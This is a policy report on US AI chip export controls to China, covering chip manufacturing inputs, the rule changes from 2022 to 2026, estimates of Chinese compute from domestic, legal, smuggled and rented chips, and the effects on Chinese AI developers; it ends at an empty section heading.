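# AI Chip Export Controls: Do They Slow Chinese AI or Raise the Cost of American Deployment?

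## AI chips, the export rules and the two claims in dispute

AI chip export controls are United States rules that require companies to get a government licence before shipping advanced AI processors to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS issued the first set in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly since, mostly tightening but sometimes loosening them. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the controls aim to keep China from obtaining advanced chips or the ability to make them, and to slow its development of competitive AI while preserving the United States' lead.

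Supporters say the rules deprive Chinese developers of computing power ("compute") and leave more chips for American firms. Critics say China adapts while American companies bear the cost. The two sides are partly answering different questions and could both be right, though they often argue as if one must be wrong. Distinguishing those questions takes some knowledge of the hardware.

### What an AI chip does

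An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding them an enormous number of times. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many of those multiplications at once. Nvidia's chips are the best known, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), calls such chips the most important physical input to AI and says that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of them.

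*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from Epoch AI, divides developers' use of the chips into training, research and deployment. Training sets the model's numbers, and for a leading model it occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Research means the experiments developers run beforehand to design a training run. Deployment, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model for its users. A developer pays for a training run once, whereas the deployment bill grows with every user and with every extra step the model takes to reach an answer. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that deployment is expected to use up to two-thirds of all compute in 2026.

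A good AI chip can do all three jobs, so a developer who is short of chips can choose which jobs get fewer. It may reserve chips for a training run and make users wait.

### Three inputs

Every finished AI chip needs processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, typically 300 mm across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. The factory makes many copies of a processor on each wafer, then cuts them apart. TSMC has almost 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers, according to IFP. It runs several generations of manufacturing process at once. Nvidia's older Hopper chips and newer Blackwells are both made on versions of its 4-nanometre process, and the later Rubin chips on a 3-nanometre one. These processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their equipment, so TSMC can move capacity from one to another, though this takes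 time.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without it, the processor would sit idle much of the time. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking eight or twelve layers of ordinary memory and running copper-filled channels vertically through the stack. An H200 carries six stacks. The only large suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

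Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory stacks into one unit. Almost all leading American AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

The scarcest of the three inputs, which economists call the binding constraint, limits how many chips the industry can make. Suppose that in one month the industry has enough wafers for 100,000 chips, enough HBM for 80,000 and enough packaging capacity for 60,000. It can make only 60,000 chips, and another wafer plant would not increase that number. The scarcest input has changed over time, and which one it is matters later in this report because two chips that look quite different to a customer may need the same scarce part.

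### The chips by name

Nvidia names its chip generations after scientists and sells several models in each. It has also designed models for China, each cut down to stay under the limit BIS had set at the time.

| Chip | Generation | On sale from | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 2020 | The standard AI chip before the current boom |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 | About three times the A100's processing performance |
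| A800, H800 | Ampere, Hopper | Late 2022 | Versions of the A100 and H100 for China, with slower links between chips |
| H20 | Hopper | February 2024 | Version of the H100 for China, with far less processing performance but fast memory |
| H200 | Hopper | 2024 | An H100 with more memory |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | Late 2024, 2025 | The B200 has a little over twice the H100's processing performance |
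| Rubin | Rubin | In production in 2026 | Successor to Blackwell |

"Older chips" here means the A100, H100 and H200. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years, and they can serve users for longer than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported, however, that Blackwell had largely displaced the H100 and H200 in new sales, and that the B300 alone made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling.

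A B300 has far more processing performance than an A100, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing performance. In data published with *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 226,324 A100s in the second quarter of 2022. These count as 71,362 H100-equivalents, or about 3.2 A100s to one H100.

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat crude unit, because it measures arithmetic and ignores memory. An H200 counts as one H100, even though its advantage is its added memory. The distortion is larger for the H20. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's, which would make an H20 about 0.15 of an H100-equivalent. But CRS describes the H20 as optimised for inference, which depends heavily on fast memory. Counting H20s in H100-equivalents therefore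 gives a fair estimate of how much training they could do, but probably understates how many users they could serve.

### The rules since 2022

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American law still applies to them because BIS claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment. BIS used this power, called the foreign direct product rule, against the Chinese firm Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced computing in 2022.

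BIS can still approve exports that require a licence, so the effect of the requirement depends largely on how it reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve the sale, and few companies bother to apply. Under "case-by-case review", it considers each application without a presumption either way. BIS can therefore change what China may buy without changing the list of controlled chips.

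The limits have changed over time. The 2022 rules covered the A100 and H100 partly because of the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. According to RAND, the H800 matched the H100's performance, and the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month but didn't correct it until October 2023. The corrected rules were based on total processing performance and performance density (roughly, processing performance per unit of chip area), and Nvidia responded with the H20.

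The main dates are these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces the first controls, a date that WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024) records; they cover the A100, the H100 and chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800.
- 2 December 2024: BIS restricts sales of HBM to China, one of eight changes listed in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.
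- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips; in May the Trump administration drops it.
- April 2025: Washington bans the H20, by Epoch AI's dating.
- July and August 2025: the administration reverses itself and licenses the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
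- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the licence requirement follows Chinese-owned companies abroad, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over the internet in another country's data centres, takes effect, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

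A chip with an American export licence may still not reach a Chinese data centre, because Beijing can also block it. In July 2025, the month Washington eased its restrictions on the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip. After the H200 decision, Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

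The chronology also shows why sweeping verdicts on "the controls" are hard to assess. Separate rules cover finished chips, memory and chipmaking machines, and Washington has not tightened or loosened them all together. Within a single year, it opened a path for H200 exports and moved to close off access to rented chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reviewed the first move and an early proposal for the second in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. It saw "mixed signals" and asked what end state the United States wants and how to measure success. Anyone making a claim about the controls needs to specify which rules they mean and what would have happened without them.

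### Two claims

The first claim is that the controls slow Chinese AI, meaning that Chinese developers reach a given level of capability, or a given scale of use, later than they would without the rules. For this to be true, the rules must reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use, even after smuggling, renting and domestic production, and the loss must hold back their work. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* states the second condition, calling access to compute a key determinant of the pace and scale of AI progress. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that both conditions hold.

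The claim that export controls slow Chinese AI compares China's progress under the rules with the progress it would have made without them. This is different from comparing China with the United States, or China's progress with no progress at all. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. A supporter of the claim can agree, because China can keep advancing and still be slower than it would have been without the controls.

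Other objections do address whether the controls slow Chinese AI. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025), Chris Miller concluded that the controls had badly hurt China's chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in its models, though they might have made those models harder to deploy at scale. He allowed that the gap in compute could still widen. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports a longer-term worry that the rules have sped up China's drive to make its own chips. If so, the controls could slow Chinese AI for some years and speed it up afterwards.

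The second claim is that the controls raise the cost of American deployment, meaning that an American company pays more or waits longer for the compute it needs to serve its users than it would without the controls.

This claim is narrower than the usual complaint that controls hurt American business. CRS reports calls to lift the controls to promote American competitiveness and perhaps keep Chinese buyers reliant on American suppliers. That argument is mainly about companies that sell chips. When Nvidia loses a sale in Shenzhen, its shareholders lose money, but a hospital in Ohio that runs an AI system is unaffected unless the lost sale changes the price, number or quality of the chips available to it. The hospital might benefit if the chip goes to its cloud provider instead.

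Each claim can be true without the other. The table gives a situation in which each combination would arise.

| | Controls raise the cost of American deployment | Controls leave that cost unchanged, or lower it |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls slow Chinese AI** | China cannot replace the lost chips; the lost revenue also means less investment in new chips and factories, so Americans pay more later | China cannot replace the lost chips; the factories make chips for American buyers instead |
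| **Controls do not slow Chinese AI** | China gets by with its own chips, smuggled chips or more efficient methods; American firms still carry the costs of lost sales and compliance | China gets by in the same ways; the rules are too leaky or too small in effect to move American prices |

The right-hand column covers two outcomes, no change and a fall, because people disagree about whether the controls raise or lower the cost to America. One side argues that they raise it by reducing Nvidia's income, which pays for the design of the next chip, and by imposing licensing burdens on data centre operators and cloud companies as well as chip designers.

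The other camp says that selling chips to China raises the cost of American deployment, and that the controls keep it down. IFP argues that in 2026 a newly made H200 for a Chinese customer uses up wafers, memory and packaging that would otherwise go into more powerful chips for Americans. The analyst firm TechInsights says in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* that, with supply tight, extra Chinese demand competes with existing customers and could let Nvidia charge more, perhaps enough to cover the 25 per cent fee that Washington takes on these sales.

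Much of the disagreement depends on whether the supply of chips is fixed. If the factories are full and cannot expand, chips for China come from the same limited supply as chips for American cloud companies, and the second camp is right. If Chinese orders lead TSMC and the memory makers to build plants they would not otherwise have built, supply grows, and the first camp has a case. Because new plants take years to build, the same rule could plausibly make deployment cheaper for Americans in its first year and more expensive in its fifth.

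## How much computing power China has and how much the rules withhold

There is no official count of the compute available to Chinese developers. The most complete public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It counts about 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chip designers, 460,000 bought legally from abroad, 452,000 smuggled in and 1.03 million that Chinese firms rented in other countries. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

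A second ChinaTalk writer also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving users. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude. Company reports give a fair idea of domestic output and legal sales, but estimates of smuggling and rental are mostly inference.

### Why Huawei can't make more

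Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies increasingly on SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, to manufacture them. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output by processing performance.

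SMIC cannot print circuits as finely as TSMC. Feith told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep the best printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

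Many of the chips SMIC makes also fail. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a larger piece of silicon (a "die") is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

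This probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The previous model, the 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and Huawei cut them to about 400. At the defect rate in the illustration, the share of good dies would rise from 18 to 35 per cent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield roughly three times as many good ones. But the new chip has only about half the H100's processing performance, less than the 910C had.

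Memory is the tightest limit in 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up this year. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip. Of the 1.5 million Ascends, Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 430,000 depend on the stockpile and on HBM smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 use slower, ordinary memory instead. Huawei intends them for processing users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does.

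Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the bank Maybank, said that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). The wait is better evidence of an AI chip shortage than the capacity figure, because SMIC also makes many other kinds of chips, but both figures come from one strategist.

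Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on Epoch AI's chip count. The company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, which cites the Financial Times. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the best Ascend. Half of the chips have ordinary memory and presumably sell for much less, but if they don't, Epoch AI's count is too high.

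### Twice, four times or more

When President Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, several think tanks warned that the chips could multiply China's supply. Their figures imply that imports could be from about two to more than five times domestic output. The range is wide because the analysts disagreed about both how many chips China would import and how many it would produce.

CNAS based its import figure on the January 2026 rule, which caps sales of each chip to China at half the number bought for use in the United States. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, some 85 per cent of them to Americans, so China could buy 850,000. A similar AMD chip brings the total to about 890,000. If Washington also licensed the H100 and every other chip the rule newly allows, the total would be 2.3 million. For domestic output, CNAS averaged two outside forecasts and got 390,000.

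*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations before that rule existed, assumed sales of three million H200s in 2026. In its median case, Huawei makes a million chips that year, half of them 910Cs and half 950s. The high case doubles that. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 of an H100 and a 950 to about 0.5, so the median case comes to roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents and the high case to roughly 1.3 million.

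*Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites an IFP estimate that China would buy more than two million chips in a year if Washington set no limit. IFP forecast that Huawei's 2026 output would equal only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. Feith repeated that forecast to the Senate and gave none of his own, so the Hudson Institute's number is the same estimate as IFP's. In the table, one B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

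| Estimate | Chinese output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Imports considered | Imports ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, H200 and AMD equivalent under the cap | 390,000 | 890,000 | 2.3 |
| CNAS, every newly allowed chip | 390,000 | 2.3 million | 5.9 |
| McGuire, median case | 640,000 | 3 million | 4.7 |
| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | 3 million | 2.4 |
| IFP | 155,000–400,000 | Over 2 million | 5–13 |

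CNAS says that H200 sales to China could reach "over twice" domestic output. Adding those imports to domestic output would more than triple China's total supply, from 390,000 to 1.28 million.

The forecasts of domestic output now look low. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is more than double the CNAS figure for the whole country. About 380,000 of that total comes from 750,000 chips that use ordinary memory instead of HBM. Without them, Huawei would make around 500,000 H100-equivalents, close to the earlier forecasts. One of the two forecasts behind the CNAS average had assumed that HBM supply would strictly limit output, but Huawei found a partial way around that limit.

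### The chips Beijing turned away

Very few of the H200s reached mainland China, and Beijing was an obstacle as well as Washington. Beijing had already refused a weaker chip, the H20. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s in computing power, before the American ban of April 2025. When Washington lifted the ban that July, China restricted imports itself, and official sales did not resume. At the earlier pace of sales, China gave up the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s a year in computing power, and more than that in capacity to serve users.

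Beijing handled the H200 in much the same way. In January 2026 officials told Chinese technology companies not to buy it "unless necessary", according to CNAS. They were also reportedly discussing exemptions for research and universities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong despite American approvals (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

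ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in August, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, as James wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

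AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of them had arrived in under four months. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China, even though it holds some American licences.

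Beijing's motives are unclear. McGuire called the refusal of the H20 almost certainly a tactic to win access to better chips. If so, the tactic worked, because Washington then offered the H200. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is harder to explain that way, unless it was holding out for Blackwells. Feith mentions that possibility and two others. Some officials may want to force Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and some may think China already gets better chips through smuggling and rental.

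### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two calculations. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI lowered that number to allow for false claims and raised it to allow for undetected cases, assuming that authorities and journalists catch about a quarter of the trade, and arrived at 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers that reporters had found in China by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000.

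The detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI's range for it is 10 to 80 per cent. A single case can also change such estimates substantially. The median for 2025 in ChinaTalk's smuggling model rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when it included American prosecutors' allegation that people at the server maker Supermicro had diverted about $2.5 billion of equipment.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both build on earlier work for CNAS (2025), so their estimates don't independently confirm each other. That work estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The main difference between Epoch AI and ChinaTalk is that Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with the computing power of two or more H100s.

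The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1.5 gigawatts would run over a million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would make the total in H100-equivalents higher.

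Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Servers that China imports through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in such data at about $11 billion or more for the year.

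The argument has several weak points, some of which the paper acknowledges. China records imports by the country that made them, while Taiwan records exports by the country they are shipped to. An ordinary server that travels legally from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore widens the gap between the two countries' figures just as a smuggled one would. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, and an average price cannot show which chips are inside or whether anyone had a licence for them.

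The $11 billion doesn't account for 1.5 gigawatts either. At the prices in the Supermicro case, it would buy about 350,000 chips (620,000 H100-equivalents), which would draw well under a gigawatt. The rest of the claim must depend on earlier years or on the firm's private supply-chain data.

Epoch AI ran a similar comparison for 2024 and 2025 and was more cautious about the result. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The trade data make it likely that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026, and perhaps grew, but they don't support a precise total.

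### Rented chips, and the sum

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent chips abroad equivalent to 1.03 million H100s, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave a range for each known site, such as ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for sites nobody has found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) set much wider bounds, from 670,000 to about nine million. The upper bound is based on how much computing power American cloud providers own beyond what American AI developers rent, so it shows what is possible rather than likely.

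Two other estimates fall near ChinaTalk's. An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that foreign data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI compute. IFP projected about one million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. It made that projection before the November rule required American licences for much of this rental.

The table shows all the channels in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI chip output by compute, so 880,000 from Huawei implies about 1.1 million for the whole country.

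| Channel | Stock around the start of 2026 (90% range) | Added during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | About 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | At least 20,000 on the mainland; 600,000 more waiting in Hong Kong |
| Smuggled | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million); Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 310,000–480,000 if the 2025 rate continued |
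| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | Little change, on IFP's projection |
| Total | 2.8–3.1 million | 1.4–1.6 million |

Chinese developers might be able to use 4.3 to 4.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The uncertainty is much wider than this range suggests, because the total adds middle estimates. It also counts Huawei's chips at their specified performance. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C delivers about 60 per cent of an H100's performance in practice, although its specification suggests over 75 per cent.

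### How much of the shortage Washington caused

Before the American controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents. Without the controls, if China had kept its earlier share, its companies would be buying 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about as much computing power as they are likely to have in total by the end of the year.

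That is probably too high, because American spending on AI has grown much faster than Chinese spending. McGuire blames the difference largely on the lack of chips, but chips are unlikely to explain all of it. IFP's figure of just over two million, for unlimited sales of H200-class chips alone, is a reasonable lower estimate. Some of those purchases would have replaced chips that Chinese firms now smuggle or rent, as Phillips-Robins points out, so China's net loss of computing power is smaller than the lost sales.

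Beijing's share of the loss is easier to measure. The United States had approved the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, and only China's refusal kept them out of mainland data centres. That refusal would account for between a tenth and a third of the 2 million to 5.8 million chips in lost purchases, and the American rules for most of the rest. This assumes that Beijing would have admitted all the other chips. But it turned away both the H20 and the H200, so it might also have limited imports of Blackwells, which would make its share larger.

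How much the American rules withhold also depends on the chip. The American ban is the main barrier to China getting Blackwells and later chips, but American licences stopped being the main barrier for the H200 at some point in 2026. Looser American rules would now add little to China's H200 supply unless Beijing changed its position.

American rules also limit how many chips China makes for itself, though with a delay. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, though it might have enough dies for about 750,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 that year. Stockpiled and smuggled memory seem to have made up for most of the shortage, so the restrictions are only now starting to have their full effect. The limits on machines that print chips are older than the chip rules and depend on the Dutch government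 as well as the American one.

### Against American compute

Published estimates of the American lead in computing power range from about six to one to more than fifty to one, largely because they measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and five American companies owned over 70 per cent, a ratio of about fourteen to one. Google alone had the equivalent of around five million Nvidia H100 chips. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

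Counting by location narrows the gap. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, a ratio of seven to one. ChinaTalk counts all the compute Chinese firms can use, wherever it is, and gets 2.8 million out of a world total of 20 million. Even if Americans used all the rest, their lead would be about six to one.

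The American lead over China looks largest when measured by annual production. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will make about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Phillips-Robins, citing public estimates from 2025, put American output at fifty or more times Chinese output. That ratio is probably too high now that Huawei has exceeded the early forecasts. Production also overstates the American advantage because Nvidia sells to the whole world. If the United States took 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would add about 16.6 million H100-equivalents, roughly eleven times what China is adding. The overall gap is therefore growing.

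Huawei lags Nvidia less in memory bandwidth, which matters for deployment, than in processing performance. With Chinese HBM alone, the chips Huawei could make in 2026 would have 1.4 per cent of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output and about 0.5 per cent of its processing performance. In 2028 the shares would be 3.2 per cent and about 1 per cent. Epoch AI calculates that even an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would let Huawei make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

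## Whether less computing power slows Chinese AI

How much a chip shortage delays a developer's next model depends largely on whether the developer cuts training, research or service to its users.

### Where the shortage falls

The length of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number its chips perform each second. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would train Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days. The same chips would need more than six months to train GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, which Epoch AI tentatively estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

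China as a whole had access to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, far more than a training run like Kimi K2.5's requires. But many companies share those chips, a large share of them is used to serve users, and a big training run needs its chips in one place. Models are also growing. Moonshot plans to make its next major model, Kimi K4, significantly larger than Kimi K3 and was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in July, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

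Research is the easiest of the three to cut, because no customer is waiting for an experiment. A developer that runs half as many experiments is unlikely to announce it, and the damage appears months later as a weaker model. This makes the loss hard to measure from outside, even if it is the most important.

Users notice a shortage of computing power within hours. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to meet a surge in demand for Kimi K3. Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and subscribers on plans costing 199 and 699 yuan a month complained that a few complex tasks used up their allowance. Huxiu's column *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes a developer's test in which the old 699-yuan plan provided about 1.94 times as much use as the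 new one, valued at the prices Moonshot charges software developers.

Moonshot had cut those prices by about a third. If the test valued each plan at the prices in effect at the time, the price cut explains much of the difference, and subscribers lost about a quarter of their allowance instead of half. Either way, Moonshot rationed subscribers more tightly while charging developers less, perhaps because it was competing harder for developers.

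American companies have limited heavy users too, so rationing alone doesn't show that export controls are to blame. Chinese use of AI also reached about 500 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day in June 2026, according to Huxiu, nearly four times the level of December 2025. The shortage hasn't stopped that growth, but some companies have had to turn customers away. Huxiu reports that Moonshot was already refusing corporate partnerships in 2024 because it lacked computing power.

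### What the companies said in November

Chinese companies spoke unusually directly about the American rule on rented chips abroad, which BIS announced on 16 November 2026. Tencent and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, reported quarterly results that week. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts the company saw no impact on its cloud business. That business mainly runs finished models, which Mitchell said it could do on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train, adding, "It sets everyone back in China."

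Tencent expects a chip shortage to affect training first, whereas Moonshot's shortage affected its users first. Moonshot's shortage came from a jump in demand, and it could limit users straight away. Tencent faced losing the advanced chips it rents, which it needs most for training, but it could keep serving users with Chinese chips. Tencent also owns data centres. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals.

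Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more guarded, saying it was too early to know how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models. He said growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering to 50 per cent or more by 2028. Revenue from AI and cloud together grew 53 per cent in the latest quarter. Wu also said that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models and that production was due to increase in 2027 or 2028.

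These executives have reasons to slant what they say. Blaming Washington gives a company an excuse for a late model, and "everyone" in Lau's remark suggests that Tencent will lose no ground to its Chinese rivals. Praise for domestic chips pleases Beijing, and Alibaba also gains from investors' confidence in those chips because it plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong. But telling investors that a flagship product will be late hurts a company, and Lau also signals to Washington that the rule is working. His admission is therefore more credible than the reassurances, though it is a forecast made two days after the announcement.

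ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026) reported on the day of the results that Tencent had produced a major version of Hunyuan every two months on average in 2026. This pace suggests that earlier shortages hadn't stopped Tencent's training, though version numbers don't show how much the model improved. Money wasn't the obstacle either, as Tencent's capital spending for the quarter was $12.2 billion, more than six times the figure a year before.

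*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power overseas. If chips alone set the pace, a doubling would mean that Moonshot expects to lose about half of the computing power it uses to develop models. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind its old schedule with every release.

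The Business Times also reports a delay at Z.ai, another Chinese start-up. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in November. It missed that date partly because American developers had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. The new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size.

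All of this comes from unnamed people who may want to influence the rule or lower expectations, but it is the best evidence so far that Chinese developers expect having less computing power to delay their models. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Because Chinese chips are so scarce, that money may not buy much extra computing power soon.

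### How far behind Chinese models are

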